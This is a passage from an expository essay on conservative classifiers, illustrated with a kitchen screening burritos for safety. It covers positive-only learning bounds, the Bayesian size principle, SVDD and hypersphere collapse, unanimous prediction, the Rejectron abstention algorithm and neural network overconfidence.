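With d features there are 2d strips. As Gonen (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning Solution Manual*, shows, the number of examples that suffices is

m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ)

If ε and δ are both 0.05, this comes to 351 safe burritos for two features and about 33,200 for a hundred.

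The formula covers the worst case, and the average loss is smaller. If we add one more safe burrito to the m examples, it falls outside the rectangle only if it sets a record, such as being the heaviest or the coldest. At most 2d of the m + 1 burritos can hold a record alone, and each burrito is equally likely to be the new one. The chance that the new one falls outside, which equals the average loss, is therefore at most 2d/(m + 1). With a hundred features and 1,000 examples, the average loss is at most 20%, and about 18% if the features vary independently.

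In *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, Hanneke (2015) uses a similar symmetry argument and also proves a bound for every class closed under intersection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the closure algorithm's error rate is at most (21V + 16 ln(3/δ))/m. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For rectangles, V is 2d. This bound grows more slowly with the number of features than the older formula because it has no 2d inside a logarithm. But its constants are large, so for the hundred-feature kitchen it gives about 85,300 examples, more than the older formula does.

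Given these numbers, measuring more features to protect against unforeseen poisons would also exclude more safe burritos. An acidity sensor would let the rectangle exclude many burritos with detergent in them, but it would also exclude safe burritos whose acidity falls outside the limits.

### When the smallest region is not in the class

Many classifiers accept an item when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. With two features, such a rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line, a region called a half-plane. The overlap of two half-planes is usually a wedge or a strip, so the class of half-planes is not closed under intersection. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) explain in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the overlap of all the half-planes containing the examples is their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched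 around them. A learner restricted to half-planes must either accept points outside the hull, which the examples do not show to be safe, or leave out some known positives.

The kitchen can use the hull, which never accepts an unsafe burrito if the true concept is a half-plane, but its recall may be very poor. In a contrived case, the safe burritos all lie on a circle in the chart of temperature against weight, and the whole circle is on the safe side of the true line. Each new burrito then lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones, so recall remains zero even after a million examples. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) state that, in general, learning from positives alone is possible exactly when the class of all overlaps of finitely many concepts has a finite VC dimension. Overlaps of half-planes include polygons with any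 number of corners, so their VC dimension is infinite.

Hanneke, Velegkas and their colleagues prove that a learner can find a good region without false acceptances if it can choose burritos for a judge to test. With two features, the learner draws triangles around the examples and asks about their corners. A half-plane that contains all three corners of a triangle contains the whole triangle, so three tests can certify the region. The method extends to many features, but it does not work when the features are all yes-or-no and the learner can only test items of that kind.

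### The size principle

The closure algorithm always chooses the smallest hypothesis. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, summarises a thesis by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum that explains why a smaller hypothesis should become more credible as examples accumulate. Suppose that someone draws the examples at random from the concept. If the concept is h and it contains |h| items, each draw has probability 1/|h|, so the likelihood of n examples is

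P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

The size principle favors the narrowest rule that fits the positive examples. In Yudkowsky's number game, those examples were 3, 5, 13 and 19. If the game is limited to numbers from 1 to 100, there are 50 odd numbers, and nine of them are from 3 to 19. Four random draws are therefore (50/9)^4, or about 950, times as likely to produce these examples under the rule "odd numbers from 3 to 19" as under "all odd numbers". If the concept were all odd numbers, it would be a strange coincidence that none of the four examples exceeded 19.

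Likelihood alone goes too far, because the rule that just lists the four numbers has the highest likelihood of all. Murphy gives a similar case: the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "powers of two except 32" better than "powers of two". To avoid such rules, the learner also needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each rule before seeing any examples. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior. Here is the calculation for the number game with invented priors:

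| Rule | Size | Likelihood relative to "all odd numbers" | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 950 | 30% | 50.3% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 2,600 | 9.9% | 45.3% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 24,400 | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The learner can add up the posteriors of all the rules that contain a number instead of picking one rule. This gives about 96% for 7, 50% for 9 and 0.1% for 99. A classifier with a 90% threshold would accept 7, 11 and 17 and reject 9 and 15.

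The priors matter a lot with so few examples. Suppose that "all odd numbers" has half the prior probability and the 1,275 possible ranges of consecutive odd numbers share the other half equally. After four examples, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" would be slightly less probable than "all odd numbers". After a fifth example inside the range, it would be about four times as probable as "all odd numbers".

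For measurements, the same reasoning produces a boundary that hardens with experience. If the examples span a range r on one feature, and the prior favours no particular position or scale, the probability that the concept extends at least a distance t beyond the range is

1/(1 + t/r)^(n − 1)

The five safe burritos span 10 °C, so a burrito at 62 °C and 300 g has a 48% chance of belonging to the concept. If 20 burritos spanned the same range, the chance would be 3%. Murphy notes that the smallest-region rule starts narrow and widens with more examples, while the Bayesian average starts broad and narrows. The difference is very small for a kitchen that accepts only burritos with more than a 95% chance of belonging, since even with five examples it would extend the rectangle by only about 0.13 °C.

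People seem to generalise in a similar way. Tenenbaum showed adults pictures of objects with made-up names. After seeing one green pepper, they applied its name mainly to other green peppers but sometimes to peppers of other colours. After seeing three, they applied it only to green peppers. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether a conservative concept can match people's intuitions, and this is some evidence that it can.

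### Taylor's objection to the sampling assumption

The factor of 950 depends on the examples being drawn at random from the whole concept. If someone picks numbers for some other reason and then labels them, every rule that fits the labels has the same likelihood, regardless of its size. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor considered a learner that looks for a simple set of good burritos and assumes the examples are drawn uniformly from it. Taylor called this "an overly strong sampling assumption".

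Uniform sampling is certainly an unrealistic assumption for a kitchen. If the cook rarely makes burritos with beans, the learner will treat a long run of examples without beans as strong evidence that beans are outside the concept. This mistake only lowers recall. Taylor's other criticism, that the method favours burritos of low complexity, is more worrying for safety. Suppose a hypothesis is a set of exact arrangements of atoms. Ordinary warm burritos can have an enormous number of arrangements, while small, cold, crystalline ones have far fewer, so adding the crystalline ones hardly enlarges the set. If they enlarge it by one part in a million, the likelihood of 1,000 examples drops by only 0.1%, so the learner will prefer a rule that includes them if including them makes the rule even slightly simpler.

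Taylor's own proposal does without a boundary. Let b(x) be the probability that ordinary cooking produces burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the system produces it. Taylor measures the system's "bits of unnaturalness" as

k = max over x of log₂(f(x)/b(x))

The expected harm from one of the system's burritos is then at most 2^k times the expected harm from an ordinary one. If the system can make only a quarter of ordinary burritos, and makes those in their usual proportions, k is 2 and the expected harm is at most four times as high. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody listed. But almost any new way of cooking produces burritos that were very improbable before, so a strict limit on k could stop the system from making anything. Taylor also warned that a long series of burritos can be very unnatural even if each one is only slightly so.

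### Contaminated positives

The closure algorithm and the size principle, as described so far, assume that every positive label is correct. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give the example of a weak student who studies a small part of the syllabus and passes because the test happens to cover it. Similarly, the kitchen might label a burrito safe because the customer who ate it was lucky.

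If that burrito was at 45 °C, the smallest rectangle now runs from 45 to 74 °C. It accepts every burrito in that range with a permitted weight, so one wrong label admits a range of undercooked burritos. Collecting more examples does not fix this. If 1% of the positive labels are wrong, a set of 351 examples has a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a set of 33,200 contains about 330.

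Murphy describes a Bayesian remedy that allows for outliers, which are examples that did not come from the concept. Discarding an example carries a penalty, but it can greatly narrow the range that the others span. Suppose that outliers have a probability of 1% and are spread evenly over 100 °C. With only the five good burritos, keeping the one at 45 °C explains the data better. With 20 good burritos spanning the same range, discarding it is more than a million times better. But if the bad burrito had been at 60 °C, the odds would be about even. The method is good at removing gross errors but much worse at removing a burrito that is only slightly undercooked.

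### Fitting a sphere

One-class methods, which learn from examples of a single class, usually tolerate some contamination by letting a few examples fall outside the boundary. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, describes two classic ones. The one-class support vector machine finds a plane that separates the examples from the origin, and support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that contains most of them. SVDD chooses a centre c and a radius R to minimise

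R² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ transforms the features, so that a sphere in the new features can be an irregular region in the original ones. Each ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside the sphere. The designer chooses ν between 0 and 1. Increasing R² by 1 adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 1/(νm) for each example still outside, so growing the sphere lowers the objective as long as more than νm examples are outside it. With 400 burritos and ν = 0.05, at most 20 end up outside. However, the sphere excludes examples because they are far from the centre, so it may leave out safe but unusual burritos and keep a contaminated one that is near the centre.

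The guarantee against false acceptances also fails for spheres, even with perfect labels, because the overlap of two spheres is not a sphere. Suppose the true concept is a large disc and the only two examples lie close together on its edge. The smallest disc containing both is centred halfway between them and extends past the edge of the true concept.

The choice of units can do far more damage. For the five burritos in the table, the smallest disc in degrees and grams is centred at 67 °C and 310 g, with a radius of 30. It would accept a 310 g burrito at 40 °C, since a difference of 27 degrees counts the same as one of 27 grams. If the kitchen first rescales both features so that the examples span the same distance on each, the disc covers only about 63.7 to 74.8 °C. The smallest rectangle is the same in any units.

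According to *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026), SVDD requires explicit feature engineering, and its computing time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. Deep SVDD replaces the fixed transformation φ with a neural network trained to map all the examples close to a chosen centre. This can fail in a new way, because the network may learn to map every possible input to the centre. All the distances are then zero, which fully meets the training objective, but the classifier accepts everything, including poison.

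*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (Chong, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) calls this hypersphere collapse and notes that avoiding it requires restrictions on the network, such as removing its bias terms, the constants added at each layer. Bias terms let a network output the centre regardless of its input. A network without them can still output zero for every input if all its weights are zero, so designers also place the centre somewhere other than zero. Chong and colleagues tested two additional penalties against collapse, with encouraging results.

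A milder form of the problem can remain. Suppose the kitchen has a detergent sensor, which reads zero for every safe burrito. The network's weights on that input have no effect on the training distances, because they always multiply zero. If training also penalises large weights, as is common, these weights shrink towards zero and the network ends up ignoring detergent. The smallest rectangle, by contrast, would exclude any burrito with a detectable trace of detergent, because both of its limits for detergent would be zero.

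Deep SVDD may also accept regions that contain no examples. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a case where the learned sphere contains a large empty space, because training pulls the examples towards the centre without making them fill the sphere. The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In a hundred dimensions, the part of a sphere within 90% of its radius has only about 0.003% (0.9^100) of its volume. If most of the examples lie in that part, the thin outer shell has few examples or none, yet it makes up almost all of the accepted volume.

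### Penalising the accepted volume

The volume penalty proposed in *Open-Category Classification* by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, addresses this empty space directly. It applies to any kind of classifier and fits in a single training objective:

loss = errors + λ·(complexity of the rule) + μ·V

V is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class, and λ and μ set the weight of each penalty. The classifier may leave out a few odd examples if including them would increase the volume penalty more than it would reduce the error term, but enough similar examples will push the boundary outwards. The terms have to be added, not multiplied. If the errors were multiplied by V, a classifier that accepted nothing would have V = 0, which would cancel all its errors.

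The main difficulty is measuring V. One can calculate it exactly for a decision tree, which sorts items by a series of cut-offs. If temperatures can run from 0 to 100 °C and weights from 0 to 1,000 g, the kitchen's rectangle accepts 10% of one range and 6% of the other, so V is 0.6%. This calculation isn't available for a neural network with many inputs, and testing random inputs helps little because almost none of them resemble a burrito. With many features, the raw V also becomes too small to influence training, as Turner acknowledges. A rule that accepts half the range of each of a hundred features has a V of about 10^−30.

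Using the logarithm of the volume would solve the second problem, and the size principle leads to the same formula. The hypothesis with the highest posterior is the one that minimises

n·log|h| + log(1/prior(h))

The first term penalises volume, and the second penalises complexity if simpler rules have higher priors. Together they determine how much simplicity to give up for narrowness, which Arbital's definition of a conservative boundary left open. In the number game, replacing "odd numbers from 3 to 19" with "primes from 3 to 19" reduces the size from nine to seven. With four examples, this reduces the first term by 4·log₂(9/7), or about 1.5 bits, so the change is worthwhile only if it lengthens the rule's description by less than that. With 20 examples, the reduction is about 7 bits. But the factor n comes from assuming random draws, so Taylor's objection applies to this formula too.

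To estimate V for images, Turner suggests compressing them with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code for each image, and probing the space of codes to find where the classifier's accepted regions begin. The number of probes still grows exponentially with the length of the code. Turner also notes that the space of codes needs enough room for unfamiliar inputs to land away from the known classes. If an autoencoder trained on safe burritos gives a poisoned burrito the same code as a safe one, no penalty on volume in that space can separate them. Turner proposes starting with an input space small enough to count V exactly and comparing classifiers trained with and without the penalty, but did not run any experiments.

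## Accepting only where every consistent hypothesis agrees

The closure algorithm uses only positive examples and can only accept items. A learner that also has negative examples can reject items too. It considers every hypothesis that labels all the training examples correctly, accepts a new item if all these hypotheses accept it, rejects the item if they all reject it, and otherwise abstains. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this the unanimity principle.

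The kitchen's five safe burritos span 64 to 74 °C and 280 to 340 g. This example adds an unsafe one that had cooled to 55 °C and weighed 300 g, and again assumes that every hypothesis is a rectangle. All the consistent rectangles accept a burrito at 70 °C and 300 g. They all reject one at 50 °C and 300 g, because any rectangle that contained both it and the safe burritos would also contain the unsafe one. They disagree about one at 60 °C and 300 g, so the classifier abstains.

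### Why it makes no errors and why no error-free method answers more

Unanimous prediction makes no errors for the same reason as the closure algorithm. If the true rule is in the hypothesis class and the training labels are correct, that rule is one of the hypotheses that must agree.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) also prove that no method with the same guarantee can answer more often. If two consistent hypotheses disagree on an item, either could be the true rule, and the training data would look the same in both cases. A method that labels the item would therefore give the same answer whichever hypothesis is true, and would be wrong in one of the two cases. They note that the usual heuristic, which puts a threshold on a confidence score, does not produce this optimal pattern of abstention.

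Wrong labels break the guarantee, but a limit on their number restores it. Suppose the kitchen mislabels an undercooked burrito at 45 °C and 310 g as safe. Every rectangle that contains all six "safe" burritos also contains the unsafe one at 55 °C, so no hypothesis is consistent and the kitchen knows that something is wrong. It can instead keep every rectangle that disagrees with at most one label. Some of these leave out the burrito at 45 °C, some leave out the one that weighs 280 g, and some include the unsafe one. They all accept the region from 64 to 74 °C and from 305 to 340 g. If the kitchen accepts only burritos in this region, it rejects some light burritos but accepts no unsafe ones, provided that at most one label is wrong and the true rule is a rectangle.

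### The area of Ohio

There are infinitely many consistent rectangles, so a program can't check them one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a simple method for classifiers that separate the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The program adds the new item to the training set as a positive and checks whether a line can still separate the classes, then does the same with the item as a negative. If a line can separate the classes both times, two consistent hypotheses disagree about the item, so the program abstains.

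Khani and colleagues solved a harder version of the problem, in which a program translates English questions into database queries. It treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols. The hypotheses are mappings in which each word always contributes the same symbols. Suppose there are three training examples:

| Question | Symbols in the query |
| --- | --- |
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
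| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

The examples don't show which word produces which symbol. The symbol "area" could come from the word "area" or from "of", and "city" could come from "cities" or from "in", so four mappings are consistent. But all four translate "area of Ohio" in the same way, because that question is a sum of training questions:

area of Ohio = (cities in Ohio) − (cities in Iowa) + (area of Iowa)

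Applying the same sum to the symbols gives "area, OH". This translation is certain even if the program cannot determine what "of" contributes. The program would have to abstain on the single word "area", because the four mappings do not all translate it the same way.

With many words, the number of consistent mappings can be enormous. Khani and colleagues first let words contribute fractional amounts of each symbol. This adds hypotheses, so it can cause more abstentions but no errors. The consistent mappings now form a convex shape in a space of many dimensions. During training, the program picks one mapping from the interior of this shape and a second at random from a small ball around the first. It answers a new question only if the two mappings give the same translation.

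Two mappings are enough because, if some consistent mappings disagree about a question, the ones that match the first mapping on that question form a thin slice of the shape, like a line drawn across a disc. A random point in a disc has zero probability of landing on a given line. So if the two mappings agree, then with probability 1 all the consistent mappings do.

On artificial data, Khani and colleagues compared unanimous prediction with fitting a single mapping by least squares and abstaining when its output was far from a whole number. They looked for training sets that favoured or hurt each method. Unanimous prediction kept 100% precision throughout and lost only recall. For some training sets, no threshold gave the least-squares method 100% precision.

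They then used GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program found the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and made no errors. For 84% of these, there was exactly one way to assemble the symbols into a query, so the program produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions. The best system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall, but no guarantee. Since 70% of 280 is only 196 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The theorem doesn't exclude such an error rate, because real English doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

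### The price of certainty

The approach dates from the 1980s. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, asked for a learner whose "yes" and "no" are always correct and which, with high probability, seldom answers "I don't know". One of their examples is the tax concept of a dependent. A learner might reasonably be unsure about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died, and they wanted it to say so rather than misclassify her. In their method, a teacher breaks the concept into simple parts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one part at a time. The learner keeps a list of every formula that fits each part and answers "yes" or "no" only when the formulas on a list agree.

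Without such a teacher, meeting the requirement takes a very large number of examples. *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (Kivinen, 1992) proves that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in this sense for every distribution, and that the number remains high even when examples are spread uniformly. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) reports that the uniform case requires exponentially many examples and that researchers had mostly abandoned the model by the early 1990s.

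This is consistent with the last section, where 351 examples were enough for a rectangle with two features, because that figure only limits the share of safe burritos that the kitchen fails to accept. Rivest and Sloan's learner must also be certain about nearly all the unsafe ones, which is much harder. If the kitchen knows that a burrito at 76 °C and 360 g is unsafe, it still can't be sure about one at 78 °C and 350 g, because some rectangle contains the second and all the safe burritos but not the first. However many unsafe burritos the kitchen tests along such a diagonal, it can't use them to decide whether another one on it is unsafe.

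The need for exponentially many examples has a similar cause. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the safe burritos occupy a tiny region near the corner where all features are zero, and the rest are spread evenly. The kitchen can reject a new burrito with certainty only if a known unsafe one lies in the box between that corner and the new burrito. This box covers a quarter of the space on average with two features, but typically only about 10^−43 of it with a hundred, so the kitchen would need far more unsafe examples than it could collect. This failure is tolerable for a conservative concept because the kitchen doesn't serve the burritos it can't reject with certainty, although a cook has to look at many that a better classifier would have thrown away.

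El-Yaniv and Wiener revived the model in 2010 under the name of perfect learning. If the class contains a finite number N of hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the unanimous classifier has

coverage ≥ 1 − (N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, coverage is at least 92.8%. The error bound for an ordinary learner, which picks any consistent hypothesis and always answers, has ln N in place of this formula's N·ln 2, so that learner's error rate in the same situation is at most about 0.8%.

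The gap between N and ln N reflects a real difference in how many tests are needed, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose that exactly one of 100 recipes is unsafe and each hypothesis names a different one. Finding that a recipe is safe eliminates only the hypothesis that names it, so the kitchen has to test nearly all the recipes to clear them, unless it tests the unsafe one early. An ordinary learner can guess after a few tests and be wrong about at most two recipes, but the unsafe recipe might be one of them.

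For infinite classes, coverage may be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for straight-line classifiers, using a case much like the last section's circle of safe burritos, where every new item falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones. But they also show that if the items come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow.

A class's star number determines whether it allows a guarantee for every distribution. The star number is the size of the largest set of items for which the class contains one hypothesis and, for each item, another hypothesis that differs from it on that item alone within the set. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) summarises the result that the best error-free method's abstention rate is guaranteed to fall towards zero only if the star number is finite. For rectangles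 it is infinite, as the diagonal of unsafe burritos shows.

Even for well-behaved data, the number of examples needed increases quickly with the number of features. Hopkins and colleagues studied linear classifiers on items spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. The number of examples an error-free learner needs to abstain on only a share ε of these items grows like (1/ε)^((d+1)/2). Halving the abstention rate therefore takes about 2.8 times as many examples with two features and 45 times as many with ten.

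They found that comparisons remove the need for most of these extra examples. Suppose a laboratory can also report which of two burritos is further toward the safe side of the line. If burrito A is safe and B is further toward that side than C, then a burrito with the measurements A + B − C must be safe under any linear rule. The same kind of addition and subtraction produced "area of Ohio". With comparisons, the number of examples exceeds what ordinary learning needs by only a logarithmic factor, for a wide range of distributions.

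### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The unanimous classifier makes no errors on any input, but these coverage results apply only to inputs that resemble the training data. After a change of supplier, for example, it might abstain on every burrito. A designer could try to get more answers by allowing a few errors, but an adversary can make rare errors common by choosing inputs that cause them.

If a classifier wrongly accepts one burrito in 10,000, an adversary who finds that burrito can order 10,000 copies and raise the error rate to 100%. A planner that finds one unsafe recipe and keeps cooking it has the same effect. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) argues that a method that decides where to abstain before seeing the test inputs can't prevent this unless it makes no errors.

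Unlabelled test inputs help because the learner can spot repeated inputs without labels. Suppose all the training burritos were safe, and burritos are unsafe only within one interval of acidity. Since no training burrito fell in that interval, it must lie between two neighbouring training values or beyond either end of their range. The kitchen can look at the whole day's planned burritos, abstain on every such region that contains more than k of them, and accept the rest. At most k of the accepted burritos are unsafe, although the kitchen still doesn't know which acidity is dangerous.

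Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this to other hypothesis classes with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the hypotheses that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still in play.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on the inputs that remain.

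Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Ordinary training software is enough for step 2. The designer builds a dataset in which each training example appears many times with h's label, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of h's label. Rejectron uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset.

Rejectron limits errors because the true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that the algorithm has not abstained on, the true rule would disagree with h that often, and the algorithm could not have stopped. It also never abstains on a training example, and since it uses only a few hypotheses to decide where to abstain, it is unlikely to abstain on many new items like the training examples. Unlike a unanimous classifier, which abstains wherever any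 two consistent hypotheses disagree, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few of the test inputs.

With m training examples, m test inputs and a class of VC dimension V, each of two quantities is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√((2V/m)·log₂(2m)) + (1/m)·log₂(1/δ)

The bound applies to both the share of test inputs that the classifier labels wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains. It holds even if the adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. For the two-feature kitchen, V is 4, so with δ = 0.05 the bound is 10.7% for 10,000 examples and 1.3% for a million. Apart from its logarithmic factor, the bound falls as √(V/m), while the error of ordinary learning falls as V/m.

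These guarantees may look stronger than they are for a system that needs high precision, because they bound errors as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. If the kitchen tests 10,000 burritos and the classifier answers on only 2,000, the 10.7% bound allows 1,070 errors, which is more than half of the answers. The guarantees also don't set a fixed limit on abstention for test inputs, and they shouldn't, since all of those inputs might be strange. The abstention rate on test inputs is at most the rate on ordinary inputs plus the distance between the two distributions.

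Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on the rate √(V/m) except by constants and logarithmic factors. A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the kitchen has 10,000 training burritos and there are 100 rare ingredients, each of which appears in one burrito in 10,000. Exactly one of them is toxic. About 37 of the ingredients will be missing from the training set, possibly including the toxic one. An adversary then orders only burritos with rare ingredients, all equally often. If the toxic ingredient is missing and the kitchen accepts ingredients it has never seen, 1% of the orders are false acceptances. If it abstains on unseen ingredients, it abstains on 0.37% of its ordinary burritos. With a million training burritos and 1,000 ingredients that are each one in a million, both figures are ten times smaller, so a hundred times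 as much data brings a tenfold improvement. More unlabelled orders would not help, because they don't show which ingredient is toxic.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. They used two test sets of 48,000 images each, and half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel slightly each time. The researchers used a simpler method related to Rejectron, which trained a second model to tell training images from test images and abstained on those that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors on both test sets and seldom abstained on ordinary letters.

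The comparison was SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only the training data to learn when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.81% in the test with capitals but 77% in the test with the adversary. The experiment confirms that unlabelled test inputs can expose repeated errors, but 3,000 near-identical copies are about the easiest pattern to detect. An adversary with many different errors to exploit could submit fewer copies of each, which would be harder to detect.

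### Faster and more tolerant versions

Step 2 of Rejectron requires software that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any dataset. For many simple classes this is computationally intractable in the worst case. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing a whole test set when it looks different from the training data is no easier than abstaining on single items, unless one makes assumptions about the training inputs. A learner that refuses a test set has found some difference between it and the training data, and that difference provides a weak test for single items. Combining many such tests reveals regions that contain almost nothing but test inputs, where the learner can abstain. Both tasks are therefore probably intractable even for linear classifiers, though they become feasible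 for this class if the learner can ask for the labels of chosen items before it sees the test set.

Assumptions about the training inputs also help. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms for abstaining on single items when the training inputs are Gaussian or consist of random yes-or-no features, with no restriction on the test inputs. Their method repeatedly looks for a polynomial in the features whose values are much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, and abstains where the polynomial is largest. The algorithms also tolerate some wrong labels.

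*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improves the method by making this comparison separately for the items that the trained classifier labels positive and those it labels negative. For rules that list several combinations of conditions, such as "unsafe if old and warm, or if undercooked and made with chicken", this cuts the running time from roughly d^√s to d^(log² s), where s is the number of combinations and d is the number of yes-or-no features. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention under arbitrary shift to systems that imitate an expert over many steps.

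Chandrasekaran and colleagues also bound the errors when no hypothesis is exactly right. Take the hypothesis with the lowest combined error on training and test data. Let a be its error rate on the training data and b its error rate on the test data. Let c be the lowest training error of any hypothesis, and η the share of ordinary inputs on which the classifier may abstain. The share of test inputs that the classifier labels wrongly is then at most

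b + (a + c)/η

plus a small term that shrinks with more data. If a, b and c are all 0.1% and η is 5%, this comes to 4.1%. If they are all 1%, it is 41%. Dividing by η makes even a slight misfit expensive, and a designer who wants fewer abstentions has to accept a looser bound on errors.

### When no hypothesis is right

Suppose the kitchen records only temperature, and every hypothesis has the form "safe above c degrees" or "safe below c degrees". With safe burritos from 64 to 74 °C and an unsafe one at 55 °C, the consistent hypotheses all have the form "safe above c", with c between 55 and 64. They all accept a burrito charred at 300 °C, because the true rule also has an upper limit but no hypothesis in the class does. More examples of the same kind narrow the range of c, so the classifier abstains less often, but it still accepts charred burritos.

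The training data reveal this mistake only if they include a burrito that no hypothesis in the class can accommodate, such as a charred one labelled unsafe, and a kitchen that has never burnt a burrito has no such example. A classifier that requires unanimity accepts whatever all the consistent hypotheses accept, however far it is from the training examples. It is therefore conservative only if the designer includes hypotheses that stay close enough to those examples.

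In the GeoQuery experiment, the class of mappings that give each word a fixed meaning contains no correct one, because "largest" means "longest" for a river and "biggest" for a city. Khani and colleagues therefore used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, and removed the training examples that their fitted mapping still could not reproduce. The 100% precision is for the version with both changes. If the training questions had mentioned largest rivers but never largest cities, single words would have seemed adequate, and the program could have confidently translated "largest city" as "longest city".

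Auditing accepted items is a useful check. The theorem rules out all errors, so a single confirmed false acceptance shows that one of its assumptions is wrong. If the kitchen tests 300 randomly chosen accepted burritos and finds no false acceptances, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to burritos like the ones tested, and a planner may later make a different kind.

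Another check is to enlarge the class. If the kitchen adds every rule of the form "safe between a and b degrees", some consistent hypotheses reject the charred burrito, so the classifier abstains on it. As long as at least one hypothesis was consistent before, adding hypotheses can remove acceptances but never create them. A cook can first inspect the burritos that only the old classifier accepts, since their acceptance depended on the narrower class. The kitchen can't enlarge the class indefinitely, because with the class of all possible rules, the classifier accepts only the training burritos. No choice of class lets the classifier detect detergent that the sensors don't register.

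A designer who knows that no hypothesis is perfect can set the weaker goal of matching the best one. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that, under some conditions, a learner can do this by abstaining on a region that shrinks as the amount of data grows, although the exact method is computationally hard. But the best hypothesis may still be bad. In the kitchen with only "above" and "below" rules, the best rule would accept charred burritos, and so would a classifier that matched it.

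Goldwasser and colleagues found a limit that more data can't remove. If the designer knows only that some hypothesis has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test data, no method can guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its abstention rate on ordinary inputs are both below √(η/8). This limit is about 3.5% for η = 1% and still about 0.35% for η = 0.01%. Random mistakes in the labels are less serious. If the true rule is in the class and each label is wrong with a probability safely below one half, Rejectron keeps its guarantee but needs many more examples.

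Neural networks avoid some of these problems because they can represent very complicated rules. But a large network can fit its training data in so many ways that, if all of them had to agree, the classifier could accept almost no new examples. In practice, designers compare a few trained networks, which may all agree on a wrong answer.

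## Making neural networks abstain on unfamiliar inputs

Networks that differ only in their random starting points often make the same mistakes far from their training data, and make them with great confidence. Suppose a network with one input, temperature, estimates the probability that a burrito is safe as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.5·(temperature − 60)

This fits the kitchen's five safe burritos, at 64 to 74 °C, and its unsafe one, at 55 °C. At 70 °C, p is 99.3%. For a burrito charred at 300 °C, z is 120, so its estimated probability of being unsafe is about 10^−52.

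Larger networks have the same problem. Many consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network divides the input space into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so an input can move outwards without limit under the same formula. As it does, the gap between the scores of the two leading classes usually keeps growing, and confidence approaches 100%. Training doesn't correct this because there are no examples that far out.

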